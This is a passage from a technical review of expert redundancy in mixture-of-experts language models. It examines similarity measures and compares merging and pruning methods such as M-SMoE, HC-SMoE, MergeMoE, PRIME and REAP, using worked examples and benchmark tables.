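They conclude that the vast majority of experts are near-duplicates, and attribute this to load balancing. But experts that do quite different things would also have a high cosine. Shares cannot be negative, so the cosine cannot fall below 0. Even two lists of 14 random numbers between 0 and 1 typically have a cosine of about 0.75. The profiles also reflect how common each kind of step is. Among the classified Qwen steps, about 46% were "other", 24% addition or subtraction, 19% multiplication or division, and 11% setup. Two experts that were equally likely to serve any kind of step would both have these shares and a cosine of 1, whatever they did with the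 tokens.

Suppose expert A has twice the usual share of multiplication and division, expert B has twice the usual share of addition and subtraction, and their other shares shrink in proportion. The cosine between their shares of the four operations is still 0.77. If both are equally active throughout the solutions, and each part of the profile has length 1, the cosine for all 14 numbers is 0.89. Two experts that specialise in different operations can therefore have a cosine about as high as the lowest layer average in the table.

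Subtracting the layer's average profile would remove the part that comes from the text. If the average matches the usual shares, the cosine between A's and B's four shares drops from 0.77 to −0.13. Researchers would then need to compare individual pairs, because the average cosine across all pairs in a layer is usually close to zero after this subtraction. They would also need to check that the remaining differences are real, for example by computing the profiles separately on two halves of the data, because subtracting the average leaves little but noise for experts with no preference.

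Some of Tsao and colleagues' other results fit poorly with the idea that experts are interchangeable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two steps of the same type from different problems shared 33% of the experts that either used, while an arithmetic step and a non-arithmetic step shared 26%. If the choice among experts were arbitrary, it should not depend on the type of step. Tsao and colleagues also blocked experts that had close matches, sparing the most used 10%. Blocking about 10% of the experts reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 93.6% to 91.9%, and blocking about 20% reduced it to 75.7%. The second drop is large for a layer whose experts duplicate one another, though tokens meant for a blocked expert may not have gone to its closest match.

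Coarse categories can also make different experts look alike, and subtracting the average cannot fix this. For example, an expert for percentages and an expert for long division would both count as serving multiplication and division. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used finer categories. It used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects each expert, then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in a layer of OLMoE. Features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6.

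Two experts can have almost the same profile over broad subjects without sharing any narrow topic, if each serves a mixture of unrelated narrow topics. Lasy and colleagues' results cannot show how often experts share a narrow topic, because their method assigns each feature to at most one expert.

The same caution applies to Mixtral. The OLMoE developers found that each of Mixtral's eight experts received close to 25% of the tokens from every kind of text, and suggested that these experts may be more redundant than OLMoE's. The similarity of Mixtral's weights somewhat supports this, but the even distribution of tokens adds little evidence.

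### Duplicates or partners

Two experts that often run together could be copies or do different parts of a job. *BuddyMoE* (2025) assumes they are similar and replaces an expert that is not in fast memory with one that often runs alongside it. But if the router has selected both for a token, the replacement is already running, so the swap amounts to dropping the missing expert and giving the other more weight. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) interprets frequent joint selection as collaboration in its own router and as limited specialisation in a rival router. The rival's joint selection scores were higher and more uniform, but neither pattern shows what the experts compute.

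Copies can also have a co-activation of zero. Selecting two copies for one token uses two expert slots to add the same vector twice, so training may favor separating them, and load balancing encourages an even split. Suppose two identical experts have router scores $c(x)+d(x)$ and $c(x)-d(x)$, where $c$ is high for the tokens they can both handle and the sign of $d$ determines which of them gets each token. If the router selects one expert per token, they never run together. If $c$ is typically three times as large as $d$ and unrelated to it, their router scores have a cosine of 0.8. M-SMoE's measure would detect these copies, but it would give the same result for two different experts with those router scores.

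*Specialization through Collaboration* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) supports the view that experts work as partners. For each of 2,812 test questions in mathematics, computer science, physics, law and psychology, Tang and colleagues totalled the weight that the router gave each expert in every layer. They then used dictionary learning to find groups of experts that tend to be active on the same questions. The groups matched recognisable functions, such as mathematical calculation, and were more focused on one subject than single experts were. Many groups spanned several layers. In DeepSeekMoE, for instance, expert 21 in layer 5 and expert 3 in layer 6 were often active together. Layers run in sequence, so experts in successive layers could be carrying out two steps of the same process.

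But adding up the weights over a question discards the information about which experts run on the same token. An expert for digits and an expert for "therefore" may form a group because both run often in mathematics questions. Groups would also be more focused on one subject than single experts are, even if the experts did not collaborate. Suppose half the questions are mathematics and half are law, and 60% of each expert's runs are on mathematics questions. If the experts run independently within each subject, 69% of the runs that two of them share are on mathematics, and 88% of those that five share. In an earlier version of the study, *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), 60% of the patterns found were among the 10% most frequent pairs and triplets of experts. The groups therefore mostly reflect frequent co-activation, which itself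 needs explaining.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a simpler account. The router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $P$ whose rows are the router vectors, so for two hidden states $h$ and $h'$,

$$\lVert Ph-Ph'\rVert\le\lVert P\Pi\rVert\,\lVert\Pi(h-h')\rVert+\lVert P(I-\Pi)(h-h')\rVert.$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions in which the hidden states lie, and the last term is small when these directions capture most of the variation. Tokens with similar hidden states must then get similar router scores. Tokens with similar scores need not have similar hidden states, and in tests on five models, tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar scores and sometimes did not. On this account, two experts serve the same tokens because many hidden states score highly with both experts' router vectors. The experts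 might do the same thing with those tokens or something different.

Routing overlap also depends on the text used to measure it. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, choosing those used most on a single paragraph. The prediction loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but it rose substantially when the text included the model's answers. Profiles computed only on prompts would have missed much of what the other 20 experts do.

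### What routing overlap adds to output similarity

Output similarity shows whether two experts produce the same result, and routing overlap shows whether the router sends them the same tokens. In the table, "similar outputs" means the two experts' outputs nearly match in direction and length on the tokens that the router sends to either expert.

| Outputs | Selected together | Likely relation | Effect of keeping one expert |
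|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Often | Copies adding the same vector twice | Small if the remaining expert gets the sum of both gate values |
| Similar | Rarely | Copies serving different tokens | Small if the remaining expert receives both sets of tokens |
| Different | Often | Partners making different contributions | Loses one contribution on shared tokens |
| Different | Rarely | Specialists for different tokens | Leaves one set of tokens without its specialist |

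Mixtral's selected experts produced relatively similar outputs, which suggests at least some overlap in their contributions. The outputs of DeepSeekMoE's experts were mostly unrelated, so experts that run together in that model are more likely to complement one another.

Router scores also show which expert would replace a removed one. If the router selects $k$ experts for a token and one of them has been removed, the expert ranked $k+1$ takes its place. A removed expert's tokens may therefore go to several different experts, and a near-copy of the removed expert won't process tokens for which it ranks too low to be selected.

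## Merging similar experts

If two experts do the same job, their average should be able to replace both. Merging methods apply this reasoning to whole layers. They group the experts, combine each group into a single expert, and give that expert every token that the router would have sent to any member. If the router selects several members for one token, the merged expert usually gets the sum of their gate values.

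Merging two true duplicates is safer than deleting one of them, because the merged expert receives both experts' tokens, while a deleted expert's tokens may go to an unrelated expert. Merging should therefore shrink a layer made up mostly of near-copies with almost no loss in performance.

### Why averaging can ruin exact copies

Most methods merge experts by averaging their weights, which only works if matching neurons are in the same positions. Experts A and B from the earlier example have the same three neurons, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), in different orders. Both turn the hidden state (2, 1, −1) into (4, 1, 0).

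Averaging the two experts position by position gives three neurons. Each uses a single vector as its gate row, up row and down column, and these vectors are (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (½, 0, ½). For the same hidden state, the first neuron's gate and up values are both 1.5, so it adds 2.25 × (½, ½, 0). The second adds nothing, and the third adds 0.25 × (½, 0, ½). The total is (1.25, 1.125, 0.125) instead of (4, 1, 0), a squared error of 45% of the correct output's squared length. Reversed signs can cause an even larger error. If B had A's neurons in the right order but with all up rows and down columns multiplied by −1, the averaged up rows and down columns would be zero, and so would the merged expert's output.

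Averaging unrelated neurons also largely cancels them out. The average of four orthogonal matrices with equal norms has half the norm of each. Because an expert's output depends on its gate, up and down matrices, halving all three reduces the output to roughly an eighth of its original size. Merging many experts whose neurons are badly aligned is therefore close to deleting them all.

### Three ways to group and average

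Li and colleagues set the pattern for later merging methods in 2023 with M-SMoE. It first reorders each expert's neurons to match a reference expert, moving each neuron's gate row, up row and down column together. It then counts how often the router selects each expert on a calibration set and keeps the most used experts in the whole model as group centres, so some layers keep more experts than others. Every other expert joins the centre with the most similar router scores. The method then averages the weights in each group, weighting each expert by how often the router selects it. Two heavily used experts would both become centres, so they would never merge, even if they were copies of each other.

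Li and colleagues fine-tuned their merged models for particular tasks and reported better multiple-choice results than an earlier pruning method. Later researchers looked for methods that need no retraining.

Zhang and colleagues group experts so that CKA is high within each group and low between groups. A variant compares weights instead, so it needs no text. They then take a plain average of each group's weights and router vectors. Their formula doesn't align neurons before averaging, which matters little for Mixtral because its experts mostly keep their neurons in the same order.

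On Mixtral 8x7B, merging experts this way reduced the average score over four groups of MMLU subjects and three other tests from 66.0 to 62.4 with six of the eight experts left per layer, and to 54.5 with four. The weight-based variant did almost as well, at 61.3 and 54.2. Deleting the experts whose removal changed the layer's output least gave 59.9 and 50.8.

Another of their experiments weakens this evidence for merging. They tried every way of deleting two experts from each layer, and the best choice scored 62.2% on MMLU, compared with 61.2% for their merged model. The search had an advantage because it used MMLU scores to choose which experts to delete, but it shows that keeping six experts unchanged can preserve at least as much performance as blending eight into six.

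Zhang and colleagues also observe that Qwen2-57B-14A loses less from merging than DeepSeekMoE 16B. They attribute this to Qwen's upcycled experts being more interchangeable than DeepSeekMoE's, which started from random weights. This explanation fits the evidence from weights. However, DeepSeekMoE lost only 3.1% when its routed experts were reduced from 64 to 48 per layer, about as much as Mixtral lost from the same proportional cut, so the starting point does not always make a large difference.

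HC-SMoE, by Chen and colleagues, groups experts by the distance between their average outputs. It starts with each expert in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose members are closest on average, until the required number remains. It then averages the weights of the experts in each cluster, giving more weight to those used more often, and leaves the router unchanged. The table gives the average percentage score over eight multiple-choice tests, with no retraining for any method.

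| Experts kept per layer | Original | HC-SMoE | Best of three pruning methods | M-SMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, 45 of 60 | 60.1 | 57.2 | 55.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, 30 of 60 | 60.1 | 52.2 | 45.3 | 32.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 6 of 8 | 67.5 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 41.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 4 of 8 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 32.5 |

Random guessing would score about 34% on these tests, so both models performed near chance after M-SMoE halved their number of experts. But M-SMoE's scores vary greatly between studies. When it reduced Mixtral to six experts per layer, the model scored 52% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 83% in Zhang and colleagues'. One possible reason is that M-SMoE cuts more experts from some layers than from others, which a later study found could make results much worse.

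The clustering rule can matter as much as the similarity measure. Chen and colleagues compared two rules on Qwen1.5-MoE with 45 experts kept. The original model averaged 56.3 on their four tests. When they judged clusters by the average distance between members, the merged model averaged 54.6 if they compared experts by outputs and 31.5 if they used router scores. When they used the distance between the two farthest members, outputs gave 39.1 and router scores 53.0. A merge may therefore fail because the method grouped the wrong experts, even if the layer contained good matches.

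By contrast, the averaging rule made little difference. Weighting by use, equal weighting and a method that combines similar neurons all scored within 0.1 points of one another at 45 experts, and within 0.4 at 30. Chen and colleagues conclude that the averaging rule matters little when the experts are grouped well. Another possibility is that many of the groups contained only one expert, which no averaging rule changes.

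### Fitting the merged expert's output

Miao, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MERGEMOE*, start from what the merged expert should output. For each group, their target is

$$E'(x)\approx\sum_j b_j\,E_j(x),$$

where $b_j$ is expert $j$'s share of the group's selections. A single expert could meet this target exactly by containing every member's neurons, with each member's down columns multiplied by $b_j$. But it would be as large as all the original experts together.

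To bring it down to normal size, MergeMoE averages the gate rows and up rows as M-SMoE does, then calculates a new down matrix from sample text. If $P$ holds the averaged neurons' activations and $Q$ those of all the original neurons, the best linear reconstruction of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$Q\approx TP,\qquad T=QP^{+},$$

where $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $P$. The new down matrix is $[\,b_1W_1,\dots,b_nW_n\,]\,T$, where $W_j$ is expert $j$'s original down matrix. This fit can restore the size of an output that averaging has shrunk. It cannot recover a distinction to which the averaged neurons no longer respond.

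MergeMoE's gains over M-SMoE were modest. Miao and colleagues kept the same number of experts in each merged layer for both methods, because they had found that M-SMoE's uneven cuts across layers could do much more damage. Shrinking Qwen3-30B-A3B to 25 billion parameters lowered the average score over seven tests from 74.8 to 73.4 with MergeMoE and to 72.9 with M-SMoE. Shrinking Qwen1.5-MoE from 14 to 10 billion parameters lowered the average from 70.0 to 66.5 with MergeMoE and to 65.3 with M-SMoE. The calibration text came from each test's own dataset, which probably raised the scores.

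The fit also needs enough calibration text. On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, the merged Qwen1.5-MoE scored about the same as guessing with 32 calibration samples but improved rapidly from 36 onwards. The same experts can therefore seem impossible or easy to merge, depending on the size of the calibration set.

### The error left by a fixed average

Even a method that averaged outputs perfectly would lose something, because the router varies how much of each expert it uses. Lasby and colleagues derive the size of this loss. Let $s=g_i+g_j$ be the summed gate value of two experts and $r=g_i/s$ the first expert's share of it. Their original contribution is

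$$g_iE_i+g_jE_j=s\,\big(rE_i+(1-r)E_j\big).$$

All of these quantities depend on the token. After merging, the layer still multiplies by $s$, but the mix now has a fixed share $\alpha$:

$$s\,\big(\alpha E_i+(1-\alpha)E_j\big).$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $s\,(r-\alpha)(E_i-E_j)$, so the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\lVert\Delta_{ij}\rVert^2\big]\approx\mathbb{E}[s^2]\cdot\mathrm{Var}[r]\cdot\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta_{ij}\rVert^2,$$

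with $\alpha$ set to the average of $r$. The three factors are the squared gate value, the variability of the mixing ratio, and the squared gap between the experts' outputs.

Suppose the summed gate value is always 0.4 and the ratio is 0.2 on half the tokens and 0.8 on the other half. The ratio then has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09. If both outputs have length 1 and are orthogonal, the squared gap between them is 2, so the error is 0.16 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.0288. The pair's original contribution has a squared length of 0.16 × (0.04 + 0.64) = 0.1088, so merging loses about 26% of it. If the outputs instead have a cosine of 0.9, the squared gap is 0.2 and the loss is only about 2%.

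In models with many small experts, the ratio is usually more extreme than this. For two unrelated experts with average loads in Qwen3-30B-A3B, only about 3% of the tokens that go to at least one of them go to both. The rest go to just one, so the ratio is 0 or 1. If each expert serves half of these tokens, the variance is 0.25, and merging loses about 50% if their outputs are orthogonal and 5% if the cosine between them is 0.9.

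The derivation treats the merged output as a fixed mix of the original outputs. Experts are nonlinear, so averaging their weights does not guarantee this, and the actual error can be very different. The derivation also assumes that the three factors it multiplies are nearly uncorrelated across tokens, which is doubtful if the router gives an expert the most weight on tokens where its output differs most from the other expert's.

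Lasby and colleagues call this error irreducible, but it is irreducible only if the merged expert combines the original experts in a fixed ratio. The router computes the ratio from the hidden state, which the merged expert also receives, so a large enough expert could learn to vary the ratio itself. An expert of ordinary size, merged without retraining, is unlikely to do this.

The formula also doesn't imply that pruning is better. For example, suppose two experts never run on the same token, always have the same gate value when selected, and have orthogonal outputs of length 1. If they serve equally many tokens, merging them loses 50% of their squared contribution. Deleting one also loses 50% if nothing replaces it, and 100% if an unrelated expert with the same gate value and output length replaces it. If the deleted expert served only a tenth of the pair's tokens, merging loses 18% and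 deletion loses between 10% and 20%. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither operation is better in every case, so the choice between them depends on experiments.

### Merging and pruning on the same model

They compared the two approaches on several models. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B with the number of experts halved and no retraining. REAP, their own pruning method, deletes the experts that add least to the output when the router selects them. Their version of HC-SMoE measures the cosine between experts' average outputs instead of the distance. They calibrated on programming material for the code and multiple-choice tests, and on stories or mathematics for the other two tests.

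| Model | Code | Multiple choice | Creative writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.811 | 0.887 |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | 0.364 | 0.542 | 0.008 | 0.728 |
| M-SMoE (merging) | 0.397 | 0.451 | 0.725 | 0.831 |
| REAP (pruning) | 0.541 | 0.503 | 0.718 | 0.857 |

Pruning preserved nearly all of the model's coding ability, while both merging methods lost around 30% or more. On multiple-choice tests, HC-SMoE did best. Researchers who favoured merging had mostly used such tests, which helps explain the disagreement. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to assign the highest probability to the right answer among a few given ones. To write a program, it has to produce hundreds of tokens, and each mistake becomes part of the input for the next token. Lasby and colleagues found that the merged models' text was more repetitive, and that their predictions drifted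 from the original model's faster as the text grew longer.

Merging also scored higher in some comparisons on tasks other than multiple choice. M-SMoE had the best creative-writing score in the table, though on another model, GLM-4.5-Air, its score was the worst of the five methods tested. On Llama-4-Scout, which has 16 large experts per layer, it scored 0.511 on code with the number of experts cut by a quarter, compared with 0.473 for REAP.

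Changing the calibration text could reverse the result. When half of Qwen3's experts were removed using C4 web text instead of programming material, HC-SMoE scored 0.449 on code and REAP scored 0.217. This is probably because REAP rates experts only on the tokens the router sends them, so it tends to delete coding experts if the sample contains little code. HC-SMoE runs every expert on every calibration token and sends each removed expert's tokens to a merged expert. REAP's advantage in the table therefore depends on knowing what the model will be used for.

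### What the groups contained

Lasby and colleagues found that when the merging method HC-SMoE halved the number of experts in Qwen3, it left many experts in groups of their own and put most of the others into a few huge groups. In some cases, one group contained half the experts in a layer plus one. For a layer reduced from 128 experts to 64, that means 63 experts were left unchanged and the other 65 were averaged into one. If the experts came in near-identical pairs, the method would ideally have formed 64 groups of two.

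Merging 65 experts into one is almost the same as pruning them. If their outputs are orthogonal and of equal length, and each token goes to just one of them, a merged expert that outputs their exact average still misses 98% of the squared output. Most of what the merged model can still do must then come from the 63 unchanged experts, so its test scores are weak evidence of whether the other 65 resembled one another.

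When Lasby and colleagues limited M-SMoE's huge groups to 32 experts, the merged Qwen3 became much worse at coding, although its multiple-choice accuracy was stable down to groups of four. Smaller groups force the method to spread its merges over more experts, leaving fewer untouched. If most experts had a near-copy and M-SMoE had matched them correctly, groups of two should have worked well. The result suggests that most experts had no near-copy, but M-SMoE matches experts by router scores and could have missed the right pairs.

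The grouped experts also had very different weights. Lasby and colleagues compared the distance between them with the distance between each expert's weights before and after instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Even after M-SMoE had aligned their neurons, the grouped experts were much farther apart than the two versions of a single expert. This is a demanding comparison, because the two versions share all their earlier training. Neuron alignment can also miss copies with reversed signs. Still, M-SMoE was clearly not averaging small variations on a common expert.

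Another of their arguments, based on a two-dimensional plot of the experts' average outputs, is weaker. Merging pulled these outputs towards the centre, by up to a factor of 100 in late layers, which they take as evidence that the router has lost control over experts with different roles. But any average of different vectors lies closer to the centre than most of its members do, and averaging unaligned weights shrinks outputs further. Pruned models automatically look better in such a plot because every remaining expert is one of the originals.

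### Choosing between merging and deletion

A more selective method could merge only the experts that have a close match and delete the rest. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, do this by solving one optimisation problem per layer:

$$\min\ \sum_{i,j} f_i\,D_{ij}\,x_{ij}+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,y_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the router selects expert $i$, and $D_{ij}$ is the scaled distance between the average outputs of experts $i$ and $j$. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if expert $i$ merges into centre $j$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the method deletes expert $i$. The method fixes the number of centres, and a solver finds the assignment with the lowest total.

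For a given set of centres, the penalty for merging an expert is its frequency of use, $f_i$, times its distance from the nearest centre, and the penalty for deleting it is $f_i\lambda$. Since both penalties are proportional to $f_i$, an expert is merged if its nearest centre is closer than $\lambda$, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.25, and deleted otherwise. Frequency affects only which experts become centres.

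PRIME also adjusts the router. A merged expert should receive the sum of its members' probabilities, so its raw score should be $\log\sum_i e^{h_i(x)}$, where $h_i(x)$ is the raw score of member $i$. If two members have raw scores of 3 and 0, the merged expert should score 3.05. Averaging their router vectors, as Zhang and colleagues do, would give it only 1.5, and the router might then not send it a token that would clearly have gone to one of its members. No single router vector can reproduce the correct score for every token, so PRIME finds the best linear approximation on sample text.

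With 80 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 128 experts left in each layer, the combined method did better than versions that could only merge or only delete.

| PRIME version, 80 experts left | Multiple choice | Coding | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging and deletion | 66.4 | 80.2 | 89.1 |
| Merging only | 64.5 | 78.1 | 88.7 |
| Deletion only | 63.5 | 66.1 | 88.4 |

However, the deletion-only version is a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues create it by setting $\lambda$ to 0, which, in the formula as written, gives every set of surviving experts an objective value of zero. The solver therefore does not favor sets that keep the useful experts.

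Their comparisons with existing methods are more informative. With 96 experts left, PRIME averaged 70.5 on multiple choice, compared with 69.0 for REAP and 65.9 for HC-SMoE. With 72 left, PRIME scored 87.5 on GSM8K, compared with 91.4 for the original model and 54.7 for HC-SMoE. REAP did badly on every kind of test with 72 experts, which is surprising because in Lasby and colleagues' experiments it preserved most coding ability with only 64. The calibration text may explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues used 32 sequences from a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, while Lasby and colleagues used 1,024 samples suited to the type of test.

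PRIME's results suggest that some experts are similar enough for merging to help. But PRIME, like HC-SMoE, compares only the experts' average outputs, so its results do not show that these experts are duplicates.

### What a failed merge shows

A merged model may do badly because the experts had different functions, or because the averaging mixed neurons that did not match. Lasby and colleagues add a third explanation, that the router can no longer control the experts separately.

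An experiment by Miao and colleagues helps to tell these apart. They grouped Qwen1.5-MoE's experts as usual but kept all of them in memory and used the exact weighted average of each group's outputs. This removes the errors caused by misaligned neurons and by squeezing several experts into one. The average score on five tests fell from 71.6 for the original model to 68.1 with exact averaging, and to 66.9 when they also built the merged experts. Exact averaging therefore accounted for about three quarters of the loss. MergeMoE's fit had corrected some of the damage from misaligned neurons, so misalignment may cause a larger share of the loss in methods that average weights directly.

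The remaining three quarters cannot come from lost routing control alone. The error formula multiplies the variability of the mixing ratio by the squared gap between the experts' outputs, so losing separate control causes error only when the experts differ on the tokens they receive. A merge that fails even with exact output averages is therefore good evidence that some of the grouped experts are not functional duplicates.

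A failed merge is much weaker evidence about shared features. Suppose two experts have half their neurons in common, these neurons produce half of each expert's squared output, and the other halves are orthogonal. Their outputs then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If each token goes to only one of the two experts and they are used equally often, even a perfect average loses 25% of their squared contribution. That loss could easily ruin the model, even though half of each expert's features are stored twice.

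A successful merge is also ambiguous evidence of duplication. Merging two experts, however different, also produces zero error if the router always uses them together in the same ratio and the merged expert is large enough to represent both functions. And if a method leaves most experts unmerged, a good test score may mainly show that the model can do without the rest.

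## Removing experts

Deleting an expert leaves the other experts' weights unchanged, so any drop in performance cannot come from averaging mismatched neurons. The size of the drop depends on what the deleted expert contributed and on what takes its place.

### What happens to the deleted expert's tokens

Suppose the router selects two experts per token, and its highest scores for one token are 0.4 for expert A, 0.2 for expert B and 0.1 for expert C. Rescaling the top two scores to sum to 1 gives A a gate value of 0.67 and B 0.33. Without B, the router selects A and C, and their rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.2. Lasby and colleagues call the replacement of B's output with C's substitution error, and the increase in A's gate value renormalisation error.

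The table gives the squared error for this token relative to the squared length of the original weighted sum. It assumes that A's and B's outputs are orthogonal and that all outputs have length 1.

| What replaces B | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| C, which is an exact copy of B | 6% |
| Nothing, and A keeps its gate value of 0.67 | 20% |
| C, which is unrelated to A and B | 30% |

Deleting an exact duplicate still causes some error here, because the router gave the copy a lower score. Replacing an expert with an unrelated one does more harm than removing it without a replacement.

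### Other reasons for a small loss

A model may also do well without B because the router rarely selects B on the test text, because B adds little even when selected, or because the benchmark does not detect the damage.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested 30 OLMoE experts, ten from each of three layers, with a label for what each expert does. For each label, the researchers generated 20 prompts that should activate the expert. The router consistently selected the experts on their own prompts, but in 80% of cases it did not select them on prompts written for other experts in the same layer. That is close to the 87.5% expected if the router used all experts equally, since OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts on each token. It still means that a benchmark without the right kind of text would seldom use a given expert.

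A single expert can matter a lot for some text. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes setting the weights of one expert at a time to zero. For a prompt about a patient diagnosed with "a serious" condition, zeroing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability that the next word was "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This shows that the expert contributes, but it does not test whether another expert could replace it, because the router still selected the zeroed expert and a copy elsewhere in the layer could not have taken over.

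### A score with no similarity term

REAP, the pruning method of Lasby and colleagues, looks for weak contributions. It scores expert $j$ by

$$S_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert,$$

where $X_j$ is the set of calibration tokens for which the router selects the expert. The score is the average length of what the expert adds to the layer's output when it runs. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer.

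REAP averages only over $X_j$, the tokens routed to expert $j$, which protects experts that rarely run. Suppose one expert runs on 1% of tokens and adds a vector of length 0.5, while another runs on 10% and adds a vector of length 0.2. Pruning by frequency deletes the first, and REAP deletes the second. Averaged over all tokens, the second expert's squared contribution is larger (0.004 against 0.0025), so deleting it causes a larger average error than deleting the first.

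The score contains nothing about similarity. Lasby and colleagues derive it from a limit on the substitution error. If expert $i$ replaces expert $j$, the length of the error is at most

$$g_j(x)\big(\lVert E_j(x)\rVert+\lVert E_i(x)\rVert\big).$$

This limit allows for the worst case, in which the two outputs point in opposite directions. If $i$ is a copy of $j$ and takes over $j$'s gate value, the error is zero, but the limit is still twice the length of $j$'s contribution. REAP then drops $E_i$ because the replacement changes from token to token, so the derivation discards the information that would identify a duplicate.

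If a layer of 128 experts consisted of 64 pairs of copies, with equal scores within each pair, REAP would delete half the experts by removing both members of the 32 lowest-scoring pairs. The layer would lose 32 distinct experts and still store the other 32 twice. Deleting one member of each pair would do much less damage. A layer may therefore contain duplicates even if pruning it with REAP gives a poor result, and a good result does not show that it contains any.

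### Removing half the experts from two large models

Lasby and colleagues applied REAP to Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 160 experts per MoE layer, and to Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters and 384 routed experts per layer. They used samples of programming, software-engineering sessions and calls to external tools to choose which experts to delete. The table shows results after deleting half the experts, without retraining. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems.

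| Model | Code | SWE-bench Verified | Tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, original | 0.636 | 0.540 | 0.690 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3-Coder, REAP | 0.619 | 0.522 | 0.674 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-Coder, least used experts removed | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.197 | 0.506 |
| Kimi-K2, original | 0.631 | 0.554 | 0.666 | 0.780 |
| Kimi-K2, REAP | 0.624 | 0.576 | 0.564 | 0.643 |
| Kimi-K2, least used experts removed | 0.056 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 0.439 |

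The effect depends on which half of the experts is removed. Removing the half that the router selected least often ruined both models, so selection frequency can be a poor guide to an expert's importance.

REAP preserved almost all of the coding ability, but the losses were larger elsewhere. Kimi-K2 lost 1% of its code score, compared with 31% of its advantage over random guessing on the multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 0.34. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 0.872 to 0.636. Its score on tool-use tasks with several turns fell from 0.355 to 0.164, even though the calibration text included tool calls.

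The code tests are also too small to reveal a modest loss. Half of the code score comes from LiveCodeBench, for which Lasby and colleagues used 182 questions. Kimi-K2's LiveCodeBench score fell from 0.434 to 0.429, a difference of one question, while the sampling error is around 0.04. The slight rise on SWE-bench is also within sampling error.

Removing only a quarter of the experts with REAP had little effect on either average. After pruning, Qwen3-Coder scored 0.624 on code and 0.748 on multiple choice, and Kimi-K2 scored 0.640 and 0.773. The removed experts mattered little for either kind of test, possibly because they duplicated others, were rarely used or contributed weakly when used.

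### The same model with different calibration text

On smaller models, the text used to choose which experts to remove matters a great deal, though it should matter little if the removed experts had copies among those that remain. Lasby and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, using either programming samples or C4 web text to choose them. One of their methods, expert activation norm (EAN), adds up the lengths of an expert's output vectors over all the tokens it processes.

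| Method | Calibration text | Code | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.558 | 0.721 |
| Frequency | Programming | 0.553 | 0.600 |
| Frequency | Web | 0.000 | 0.709 |
| EAN | Programming | 0.554 | 0.603 |
| EAN | Web | 0.000 | 0.713 |
| REAP | Programming | 0.551 | 0.665 |
| REAP | Web | 0.508 | 0.702 |

Removing 32 experts per layer with EAN can leave coding performance intact but damage multiple-choice performance, or do the reverse. Most of the capacity that looks spare on one kind of test is therefore used on the other.

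The zeros could have causes other than the loss of all the programming experts. Several of these pruned models could not produce coherent text. The programming samples also used the model's chat format, which web text lacks, so pruning calibrated on web text may have removed experts that handle this format. A multiple-choice test would not reveal the problem.

When half the experts are removed, it is easier to see that pruning for one task harms others. When REAP used programming samples to choose which experts to remove, Qwen3-30B's code score fell by only 3%, but the model lost 58% of its advantage over guessing on multiple choice. So the claim that half of this model's experts are removable holds mostly for code. ERNIE-4.5-21B scored 0.523 on code before pruning, 0.441 after pruning with programming samples, and 0.008 after pruning with web text.

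Removing half of Mixtral's experts, by contrast, reduced its code score by 44%, from 0.296 to 0.165, even with programming samples. On multiple choice, it lost only 16% of its advantage over guessing, and the result was nearly the same with web text. One would expect this from eight experts that each handle many kinds of text. But Mixtral's experts also have the most similar weights of any model discussed here, and if that similarity meant they were duplicates, removing half of them should have done little harm.

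In a sharper example within mathematics, Wang and colleagues used 32 training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to choose which half of Qwen3-30B's experts to delete. They then tested the model on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set. Deleting the least used experts raised the GSM8K score slightly, from 86.4% to 87.8%, but lowered the MATH-500 score from 90.0% to 27.4%. Choosing the experts with REAP instead gave 84.4% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH-500.

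The drop depends partly on how closely the calibration text resembles the test. The pruned model did better on AIME, an American mathematics competition with harder problems, when its experts were chosen using earlier AIME problems. Wang and colleagues used the 2023 problems to choose experts and deleted the least used half, which lowered the score on the 2024 problems from 73.3% to 53.3%.

### Replacing experts with constants

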